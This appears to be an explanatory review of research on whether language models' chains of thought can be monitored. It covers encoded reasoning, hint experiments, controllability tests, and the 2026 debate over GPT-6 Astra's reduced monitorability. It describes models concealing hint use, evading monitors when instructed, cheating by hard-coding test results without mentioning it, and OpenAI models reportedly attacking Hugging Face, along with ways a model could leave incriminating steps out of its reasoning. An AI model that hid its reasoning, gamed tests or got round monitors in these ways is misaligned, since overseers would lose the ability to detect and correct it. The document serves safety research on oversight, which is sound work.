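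*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that a model can learn to encode its reasoning if researchers train it to. In a post of the same name, Roger and Greenblatt propose having a weaker, trusted model paraphrase a stronger model's text before other copies of the stronger model read it.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each chain at five points, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue eight times from there. The models usually recovered, even when random characters made up a third of the latest step and left it unreadable. Paraphrasing everything the model had written so far caused the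 most consistent drop in accuracy, although most answers were still right.

Von Recum and colleagues found a simpler explanation for this than hidden information in the original wording. In unaltered chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, often with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". The paraphraser removed many of these phrases, which lowered the share to about 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, the chains became 22% to 62% shorter. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of problems that the models usually got right by three percentage points. Paraphrasing also changed much more text than the other edits, which affected only the latest step.

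Wording can also affect training. *Shape of Thought* reports that models learned better from human-written solutions after a language model reworded them in a style closer to its own. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of a code in the wording, while unchanged accuracy is fairly good evidence that the model did not depend on one.

Training a model on unfamiliar wording can keep that wording from distracting it. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed no worse after training on paraphrased versions of its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model hadn't been encoding hidden reasoning. OpenAI has since reported no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text in Astra. Paraphrasing can't rule out every code, though, because a model could store information in something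 a good paraphrase preserves, such as the order in which it considers cases.

### Reasoning in an unfamiliar code

Researchers can also tell a model to reason in an unusual form and measure how much accuracy it loses. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* did this by placing unusual constraints on the tokens models could write. If the models had translated their reasoning into the permitted tokens, many transcripts should have shown signs of it, and those transcripts should have led to right answers more often than seemingly meaningless ones. Apart from a few hand-picked examples, the tests showed little sign of this. The post suggests that translating leaves less of the model's limited computation for solving the problem, especially when the constraint is far from anything in its training. According to the post, Guo and colleagues also found that models struggle to reason in ciphered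 language.

Models do somewhat better at reading codes. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced some words in tasks with others, either one for one, which a reader could in principle undo, or irreversibly. Six models did slightly but consistently better with the reversible version on four datasets, so they must have worked out part of the code.

Writing in unfamiliar notation can be much harder. On *EsoLang-Bench*, leading models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming tests scored at most 11% in obscure programming languages, and examples in the prompt made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect because writing the program was the task itself, not a way to record reasoning. All these results also come from models that had not been trained in the notation they had to use.

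### A vocabulary learned from scratch

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method that trains language models to reason in tokens that have no meaning at the start. The researchers added 64 new tokens, labelled with letters, to existing models such as Qwen3-8B and gave each a random initial vector.

The first stage of training repeats two steps three times. In the first step, the model sees a question, a written chain of thought, a string of new tokens and the answer. An attention mask lets the new tokens draw on the written chain but hides the chain from the answer, so information in the chain can reach the answer only through the positions of the new tokens. In the second step, the model generates a string of new tokens from the question alone and learns to follow it with the right answer. The strings are random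 the first time the first step runs, and the model generates them after that. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model when another model rates its response highly.

After training, the model writes up to 128 of the new tokens and then responds in ordinary text. When asked how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20, one model wrote a string that began with R, C, M, BA before giving the correct answer, 1,116. A model that wrote out its reasoning split the same problem into numbers ending in 0 and numbers ending in 5 and counted each group.

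The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and on questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct answer.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | HotpotQA F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason in steps | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 |
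| Answers without written steps | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | 136 |
| Written steps, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 |
| New tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0 | 118 | 49.0 | 149 |
| New tokens, first stage only | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 |
| New tokens, both stages | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 |

In mathematics, the model trained with both stages came within two points of the one trained on written steps, using 11.6 times fewer tokens. It did slightly better on HotpotQA. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.0% for written steps. Reinforcement learning alone achieved little because the new tokens had no meaning for the model at the start of training.

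The token counts include the response, which matters most on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B scored 24.4% on AIME, compared with 25.6% with written steps, but it produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these were new tokens, so about 3,300 were ordinary ones, and the model probably did much of its working in that readable text. The MATH-500 result is better evidence of encoded reasoning because the whole output averaged only 144 tokens. However, stepwise internalisation came within about two points of that result without any new vocabulary.

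A choice among 64 tokens carries six bits, so a sequence of 128 such tokens can carry at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes. But the model can also use the hidden states at those positions to produce its answer, and these hold far more information. The new tokens might therefore help in the same way as filler tokens.

Three results suggest that the choice of tokens also matters. Models trained with a fixed row of pause tokens did worse than the untrained model. Performance improved as the vocabulary grew from one new token to 64, then levelled off or declined. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each string, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the untrained model's score. Shuffling the steps of a written chain lowered accuracy similarly, from 92.6% to 81.6%. However, a scrambled string may confuse a model even if the original order carried no information, and the same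 objection applies to paraphrasing.

Ramji and colleagues also found that the model used a few of the tokens much more often than the rest, roughly as people do with words. They see this as a sign of a learned language. Uneven use alone doesn't show that the tokens have stable meanings, and nobody has yet translated them.

The whole string of new tokens counts as one opaque path under Sheffield and colleagues' definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with tokens that already have meanings, which training may or may not preserve.

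### Chains that became hard to read

The best-known measurements of illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 turned out to be unreliable. A researcher who posts as Jozdien had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and used GPT-4o to rate how illegible the chains of thought were. The average score was about 4.3, and a fifth of the chains scored 7 or more. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different company hosting the model. The average fell to 2.28, and no chain scored above 5.

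R1 also answered more questions correctly on the new host (40.5%) than on the original one (36.6%). In the original run, 42 of the 60 least legible chains had led to wrong answers. On the questions with the least legible chains, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. The gibberish probably appeared because the first host had set the model up badly. Jozdien accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its conclusions, but pointed out that illegible text might still help a model, though less than legible text would. Nostalgebraist agreed that the new run hadn't tested this.

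The evidence from OpenAI's o3 is stronger because it comes from the developer's own training run. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common during training, and they increasingly referred to people or systems that might be grading or monitoring the model. The researchers noticed these terms only through extensive manual review, and a search for words like "grader" or "monitor" would have missed them.

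According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, other words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" also became much more common, but their meaning varies with the context. Their use grew faster on science questions than on tests of alignment. If the model had developed these words to hide bad intentions, we would expect their use to grow faster on the alignment tests.

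### Code, shorthand or residue

Odd text in a chain of thought might be a code that helps the model reason, a shorthand that has drifted from ordinary usage, or a leftover from training that does nothing. Deleting the text should lower accuracy if it is a code or a shorthand, and should have no effect if it is a leftover. Unlike a code, a shorthand is something a reader could learn from context and replace with plain English.

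"Watchers" looks like shorthand, since OpenAI's researchers worked out what it meant by reading enough examples. The unusual words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning may be similar. The model's system card, quoted in a discussion under the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*, reports that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens are in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often make sense in the English sentences around them, so a translator could recover the meaning. But they are also more common when the model gets stuck in repetitive loops, which suggests that some of them result from a fault.

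Repeated phrases are the most likely to be residue. The discussion mentions a chain that repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times, and o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Once a phrase has started to repeat, further copies carry almost no information, so they would be a very inefficient code. They could still serve as filler, and showing that they do nothing would require deleting them and measuring accuracy. One commenter, citing versions of o3 from before its safety training, says that the extreme repetition came mostly from that training but that the shifts in meaning were already present before it.

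*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* also describes several training runs in which small models derived from R1 reached high accuracy on mathematics problems with nonsensical tokens in their reasoning. This happened especially when the researchers had made the sampling more random. The accuracy doesn't show that the nonsense helped. A model that often samples stray tokens during training may learn to work around them, much as the models in von Recum and colleagues' tests recovered from random characters.

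Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about how reinforcement learning changes a chain of thought if developers don't try to keep it readable. One side expects the meanings of words to drift by default, as they did in o3. It also cites R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1 whose reasoning was so hard to read that DeepSeek added training on human-style reasoning for R1. The other side replies that o3 is an outlier, and that models from many other developers, including some more capable than o3, write much closer to ordinary English. Those developers may have trained their models to write readable chains, deliberately or by accident. Most of them haven't published enough about their training to check, so the legibility of their models' reasoning is weak evidence for either view.

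## Experiments on whether needing written reasoning makes it trustworthy

A monitor that reads chains of thought would be most reliable if a model could not do serious harm without writing down something that gives it away. Korbak and colleagues make a qualified case for this, which depends on four claims:

- The most serious harms require hard tasks, such as carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack.
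- A hard task takes many dependent steps, and a transformer has to write some of them down.
- People can read what the model writes.
- The text includes the part that would reveal the harm.

The theorems and depth measurements are evidence about whether reasoning steps must pass through text, and the studies of encoded reasoning are evidence about whether people can read that text. Whether the text includes the incriminating part of the reasoning is a separate question, since that part could stay in hidden states. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

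A model's tendency to reason in writing is a weaker safeguard than a need to do so, because further training could remove the tendency. Several groups have therefore tested whether written reasoning reveals more when a model cannot complete the task without it.

### Hints to copy and hints to work out

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two roles for a chain of thought. In rationalisation, the model has already settled on an answer and the text justifies it, so the text may not give the real reason. In computation, the model can't reach the answer in one forward pass and has to write out the working. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes this distinction and the accompanying experiment.

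Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models difficult multiple-choice science questions, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint put that answer in a tag that looked like information about the question. A complex hint gave a rule for working it out, such as numbering the letters from A = 0 and taking the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, so the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C.

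When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer far more often than they did without the hint, and they frequently didn't mention the hint. With complex hints, they chose the hinted answer only about as often as they did without one. When they did follow a complex hint, they often wrote out the working.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. They tested each model on 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, because a model may be more likely to follow a hint when it can't answer the question. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved the rate at which the model followed complex hints and barely changed the rate for simple ones. The models in the original experiment therefore probably followed some complex hints because they couldn't answer the questions.

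The main measure is how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the hinted answer with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5 across the 11 models. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models, and GPT-5.5's fell to 5 points. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest difference, 17 points, but it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often and almost always showed its working.

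These results replicate the original pattern but don't fully establish its cause. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode the hint, or because having to reason about the hint explicitly makes the model less likely to follow it. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron3-120b and OLMo3-32B, also had little room to improve because they seldom followed even simple hints silently.

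How often a model followed hints was a poor predictor of how often it omitted them from its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for omitting them. GPT-5.5 omitted them most often, though it followed only a moderate number. The omission rate matters more to a monitor, which can deal with a suggestible model as long as the reasoning shows what influenced it.

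### When a model could have stayed silent

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode a hint. They took the model's accuracy with written reasoning and subtracted its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. They tested five kinds of hint, including letter arithmetic, multiplication, elimination puzzles and a formula applied several times in a row, each at three levels of difficulty. With written reasoning, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint, so the differences mostly reflect how well each model could decode hints without it.

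Most models solved the elimination puzzles in a single pass, but gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning for them. OLMo3-32B also needed it at the two harder levels, where its accuracy without a chain of thought fell from 83% to 28% and then 4%. Most models needed to write out the multiplications. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on these by 44 to 56 points and Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

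Longer numbers did not necessarily make a hint harder. The multiplication hints require only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. For a model that uses only those digits, 42098 × 4657 should be no harder than 381 × 350. This may be why most models did about equally well at all three levels, although Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B did worse as the numbers grew.

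Models usually mentioned the hints they used, even hints they could decode without written reasoning. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, and it was no higher where written reasoning was unnecessary. This is good news about current models, but it means that much of the visible reasoning in these tests appeared because models tend to write their reasoning out, rather than because they needed to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training entrenched this habit, and warn that training against a monitor could remove it.

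Tests on OLMo 3, whose developer has published versions from several stages of training, found signs that it became less open about using hints after further training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, it followed simple hints 19% of the time and failed to acknowledge the hint in 43% of those cases. Often it worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would go with the hint anyway. After further training on preferences between responses, it followed only 15% of hints but failed to acknowledge them in 57% of those cases, and it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer. Reinforcement learning then reduced the share of hints it followed to 10% without significantly changing how often it failed to acknowledge them. These results come from one model family, but they show that a model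 can become less suggestible and less open at the same time.

### Clues that a model cannot use silently

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a stricter version of the hint experiment. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The clue pointed to the right answer, so a model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues and estimated how often each model could decode each one immediately. Clues that a model could decode immediately at most 1% of the time counted as requiring a chain of thought.

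Across 21,272 runs with such clues on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This criterion is lenient because a model can meet it by showing the steps without mentioning the clue. When METR required the models to acknowledge the clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was complex. In METR's example, a clue says the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondered what 16 plus 7 was. The reader can see the whole calculation but gets a false account of where it came from.

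A monitor may be able to detect that a model used a clue even when the chain of thought is not a true account of the model's reasoning. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but did not tell it whether there had been a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which the model had solved the problem itself. Its detection rate was about 99% even for clues that models could decode immediately.

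The experiment's design made detection easier, because the prompt insistently told models to use the clues and the honest solutions came from easier problems with different prompts. Expert prompters spent 119 hours looking for instructions that would make models hide their working. They could make models less open about easy clues but not about hard ones. Their instructions, such as telling the model to reason like a caveman who feels the answers from trees and stars, also made the text so odd that the detector could flag it. METR only tried prompting, so a model trained to hide its reasoning might hide it better.

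### OpenAI's test suite

Hints cover only one kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, presents 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and check whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took.
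- Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

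In intervention tests, nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model chooses B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. At least three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs are then due to the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's measure, a monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share of the B answers, whichever ones it flags. A monitor that flags 60% of the B answers gets 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

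OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in open-weight models given misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the final answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

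Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned for longer. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs caused no meaningful decline in how well monitoring worked, although OpenAI doesn't rule one out at larger scales. Monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether they can see reasoning about sycophancy. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint, or done anything "sketchy", helped somewhat, and its new chain of thought revealed more than its reply.

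### Small models that reason at length

A large model that reasons briefly can often perform as well as a smaller one that reasons at length. To compare the two, OpenAI built a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to about 100 times, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran each model with several amounts of reasoning and compared models of equal capability.

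In general, a smaller model with a long chain of thought could nearly match the capability of a larger one with a short chain, and was easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computation to produce its answer and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax and thinks developers may have to accept them in high-stakes uses.

The necessity argument predicts such a trade, since the larger models were deeper and wider and could do more computation per token. But a longer text also gives a monitor more to read, whether or not the model needed the extra text. Bürger and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't measure necessity explicitly, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

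### Harms that take little thought

Even a perfect result on hard tasks wouldn't cover harms that are easy to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability that monitoring will miss harms that don't need complex reasoning. METR lists as examples flattering a user, behaving slightly differently during a test, and marking down a job applicant for belonging to a protected group. Korbak and colleagues expect easy harms to become more important as people begin to routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

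One argument is that the most severe risks usually involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. Developers can test whether a particular model needs written reasoning to do this, instead of assuming that it does. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing whether the model could cause a catastrophe using only latent reasoning. Developers can also make bad behaviour harder to carry out without written reasoning. METR gives the example of a model that can lie in a single forward pass. If investigators question two copies of the model separately, the copies have to coordinate their lies, which is more likely to require written reasoning.

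How hard a task is depends on the model, so a developer would have to repeat these tests for every new one. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) needed chains of six linked facts to make written reasoning necessary for most of their models, but chains of 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For a cautious estimate, the developer would also have to test with filler tokens, which help some models answer without written reasoning.

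### Hints as a stand-in for dangerous plans

METR itself calls clue use a rather strained analogue of the behaviours that monitors are meant to catch. Models in hint experiments have no plan of their own to hide. In other experiments, researchers tell the model to misbehave and hide it, which is closer in some ways to a model hiding a dangerous plan. Emmons and colleagues found that models evaded a monitor only when they were given detailed advice on how to do so or allowed repeated attempts.

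Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that such instructions make monitoring look easier than it is, because models tend to discuss the instructions in their reasoning. They presented an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices, in two ways. In one version the user mentioned it in passing, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. The monitor knew which detail to look for.

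When models chose between two everyday options, such as flights, the monitor detected 62% of the decisions changed by a detail if the model had been told to hide the reason, but only 16% if the detail was a passing remark. A system prompt telling the model to focus on practical factors reduced the 16% to 5%, though the detail still changed decisions almost as often. When models chose a programming library, however, the monitor caught more than 90% of cases in both versions. On OpenAI's metric, the scores for passing details were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in the four kinds of task, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's own suite.

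Duzan and Cooper Stickland then made the detail hard to use. In a simplified example, they replaced the statement that an airline had broken labour laws with a series of facts: another company operated the airline, that company used a contractor, and the contractor had withheld overtime pay. The actual series were longer and scattered through the prompt. On the everyday choices they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%, and for Opus 4.5 from 6% to 76%.

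This supports the necessity argument, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed decisions. Some of those decisions may not have depended on the whole chain, since a stray mention of unpaid overtime could deter a model even if it never traced who owns what. For the Claude models, the monitor also saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out the relevant part.

### A necessary chain that leaves out the reason

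A model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out what influenced that answer. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that has to reason at length to understand a task and realise that it can't solve it honestly. It may then need no further reasoning to decide to write the expected test results directly into its program. Its chain of thought would include the necessary reasoning about the task without mentioning the decision to cheat.

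Their experiments show a harmless version of this in models with up to 31 billion parameters. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to use a patient's record to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one item from the record and generated about a thousand new chains of thought to see how often the diagnosis changed. If the model is right 50% of the time with an item and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its right answers depended on that item.

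By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never described either as a reason for the diagnosis. Rationalisation can't explain these omissions, because the model couldn't have produced the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the two items acted separately, in a final step after the necessary reasoning was complete. They took chains written without the item, kept that reasoning fixed, and added the item at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The effect was only about 7% of its full size for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, but a reader couldn't see it there.

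This contradicts the claim that necessary text reveals whatever matters, but the influence here is a slight bias spread over many steps. A plan that itself takes many consecutive steps may be much harder to leave out of the text. Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to become monitorable in that case, provided the text stays legible, the model has little control over it and nobody has trained the model against a monitor. They think the complex hints in Emmons and colleagues' experiment were very likely of this kind, which would explain its favourable results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitoring was also easier on the MonitorBench benchmark when a condition shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a cue mainly affected the final answer.

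How far written reasoning can be trusted therefore depends largely on how much dedicated reasoning real misbehaviour takes. An agent may need almost none to cheat by hard-coding test results, but a great deal to work out whether it is in training before deciding how to behave. Bürger and colleagues leave measuring this to future work.

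## Developers' reports on deployed models

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its system cards, the reports on how it tested each new model, would include CoT controllability alongside monitorability. CoT controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain or look like. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to keep signs of misbehavior out of it, so a low score is better for monitoring.

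### Following instructions about the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, the model may have to think only in lower-case letters or avoid a word that is central to the problem. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

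The lowest score among 13 reasoning models was 0.1%, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The models generally understood what to do. Their reasoning often included remarks that they were breaking the rule, but they continued to break it.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought than smaller ones, but all had less when they reasoned for longer. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a forum post on the same study, control also fell on harder problems. Reinforcement learning reduced it too. The control score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly.

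OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* points out that the study hadn't tried to raise the scores by fine-tuning. METR (2026) raised controllability to 8.8% with a small amount of fine-tuning. METR suspects that the ability was already latent in the model, in which case accidental training pressure might also bring it out. METR had not yet tested whether the fine-tuned model was harder to monitor.

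### GPT-6 Astra

Scores were higher for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes much of the system card, gives results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra complied with the instructions in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Length matters because a longer chain gives a model more chances to break the instruction. Suppose a chain of 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences, one violation counts as failure, and violations are independent. A model that obeys the instruction in 99% of its sentences then complies in about 60% of its chains. At 96.4% of sentences, it complies in 16% of chains, and at 92%, in less than 2%. The jump between models could therefore come from a fairly small improvement in how reliably they control each sentence. However,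 comparing chains of equal length may understate the practical difference, since Astra can often solve a problem with a shorter chain.

OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. Even the monitor that saw everything did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol for most output lengths, although the one that saw only actions and outputs did better.

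The decline was uneven, and on some tests Astra was almost perfectly monitorable or about as monitorable as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the losses were mostly in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have a reason not to show its thinking. It also reports that monitorability depended on whether the task fully required a chain of thought, as the necessity argument predicts.

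According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is nevertheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Astra's lower monitorability weakens some of the evidence for its alignment. If a monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less about its intentions will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this objection to several alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), though not to those based on behaviour alone. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

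When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at this in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning inside ordinary text that seems to be about something else. In one test, the model had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem without a monitor noticing. It could solve such problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always caught it. OpenAI infers that evading monitors may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

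This test may have favoured the monitor, which had been told to look for an irrelevant mathematics problem. The inference also has a gap, because a model could write out the harmless part of a hard task and omit the incriminating part. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary's notebook, which is useful for recording train times even if the secret police read it, as long as the plot is left out. Bürger and colleagues' programming agent, which reasons at length about a task and then cheats without mentioning it, would be an example of such a model.

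### The dispute over recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. Looping adds computation that produces no text, so it increases opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable steps.

*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) collected the first reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other critics worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

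Within hours, Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI has thus confirmed that Astra uses some recurrent depth, but these statements do not give the number of layers it repeats or how often it repeats them.

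A factor of two is small compared with what latent reasoning would add. In Sheffield and colleagues' 60-layer example, 1,000 latent steps made the opaque path 1,000 times longer. But if Pachocki's figure covers only one token and the loops share a key-value cache, the opaque path could extend across many tokens.

Three researchers at Redwood Research responded to the press report. Ryan Greenblatt, writing before the system card came out, said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He assumed that the looping was limited and that Astra still depended on its chain of thought, though less than before. He worried more that developers would keep adding opaque computation until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. Buck Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Alex Mallen argued that outsiders would find it harder to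 know whether OpenAI was being safe, because the monitorability tests that might reassure them don't exist yet.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt says that Redwood's investigation relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. If the models had reasoned in hidden states, this would have greatly undermined the investigation.

Pachocki's reply reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called it "great news" that the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor, but still urged companies not to increase it further. Outsiders had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements. The 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Pachocki, had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing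 its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

### Why monitorability fell

The cause of the decline is not established. Tomek Korbak, who was then investigating it at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak found that controllability correlated strongly with no-CoT ability across a few generations of models. OpenAI accepts that recurrent depth had some effect but considers that effect small.

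OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the three had worried that a change at the company might make it easier for its models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns.

Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier GPT models. Researchers measure this with a no-CoT time horizon, the human working time for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time when it must answer immediately. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra's at about 30 minutes in mathematics, but warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and put it at 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly all of them. An earlier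 forecast based on the same tasks gave a median prediction that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Some of Astra's largest gains were on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups. However, a time horizon does not measure the number of serial steps, because a problem that takes a person half an hour may split into parts that a model can compute in parallel.

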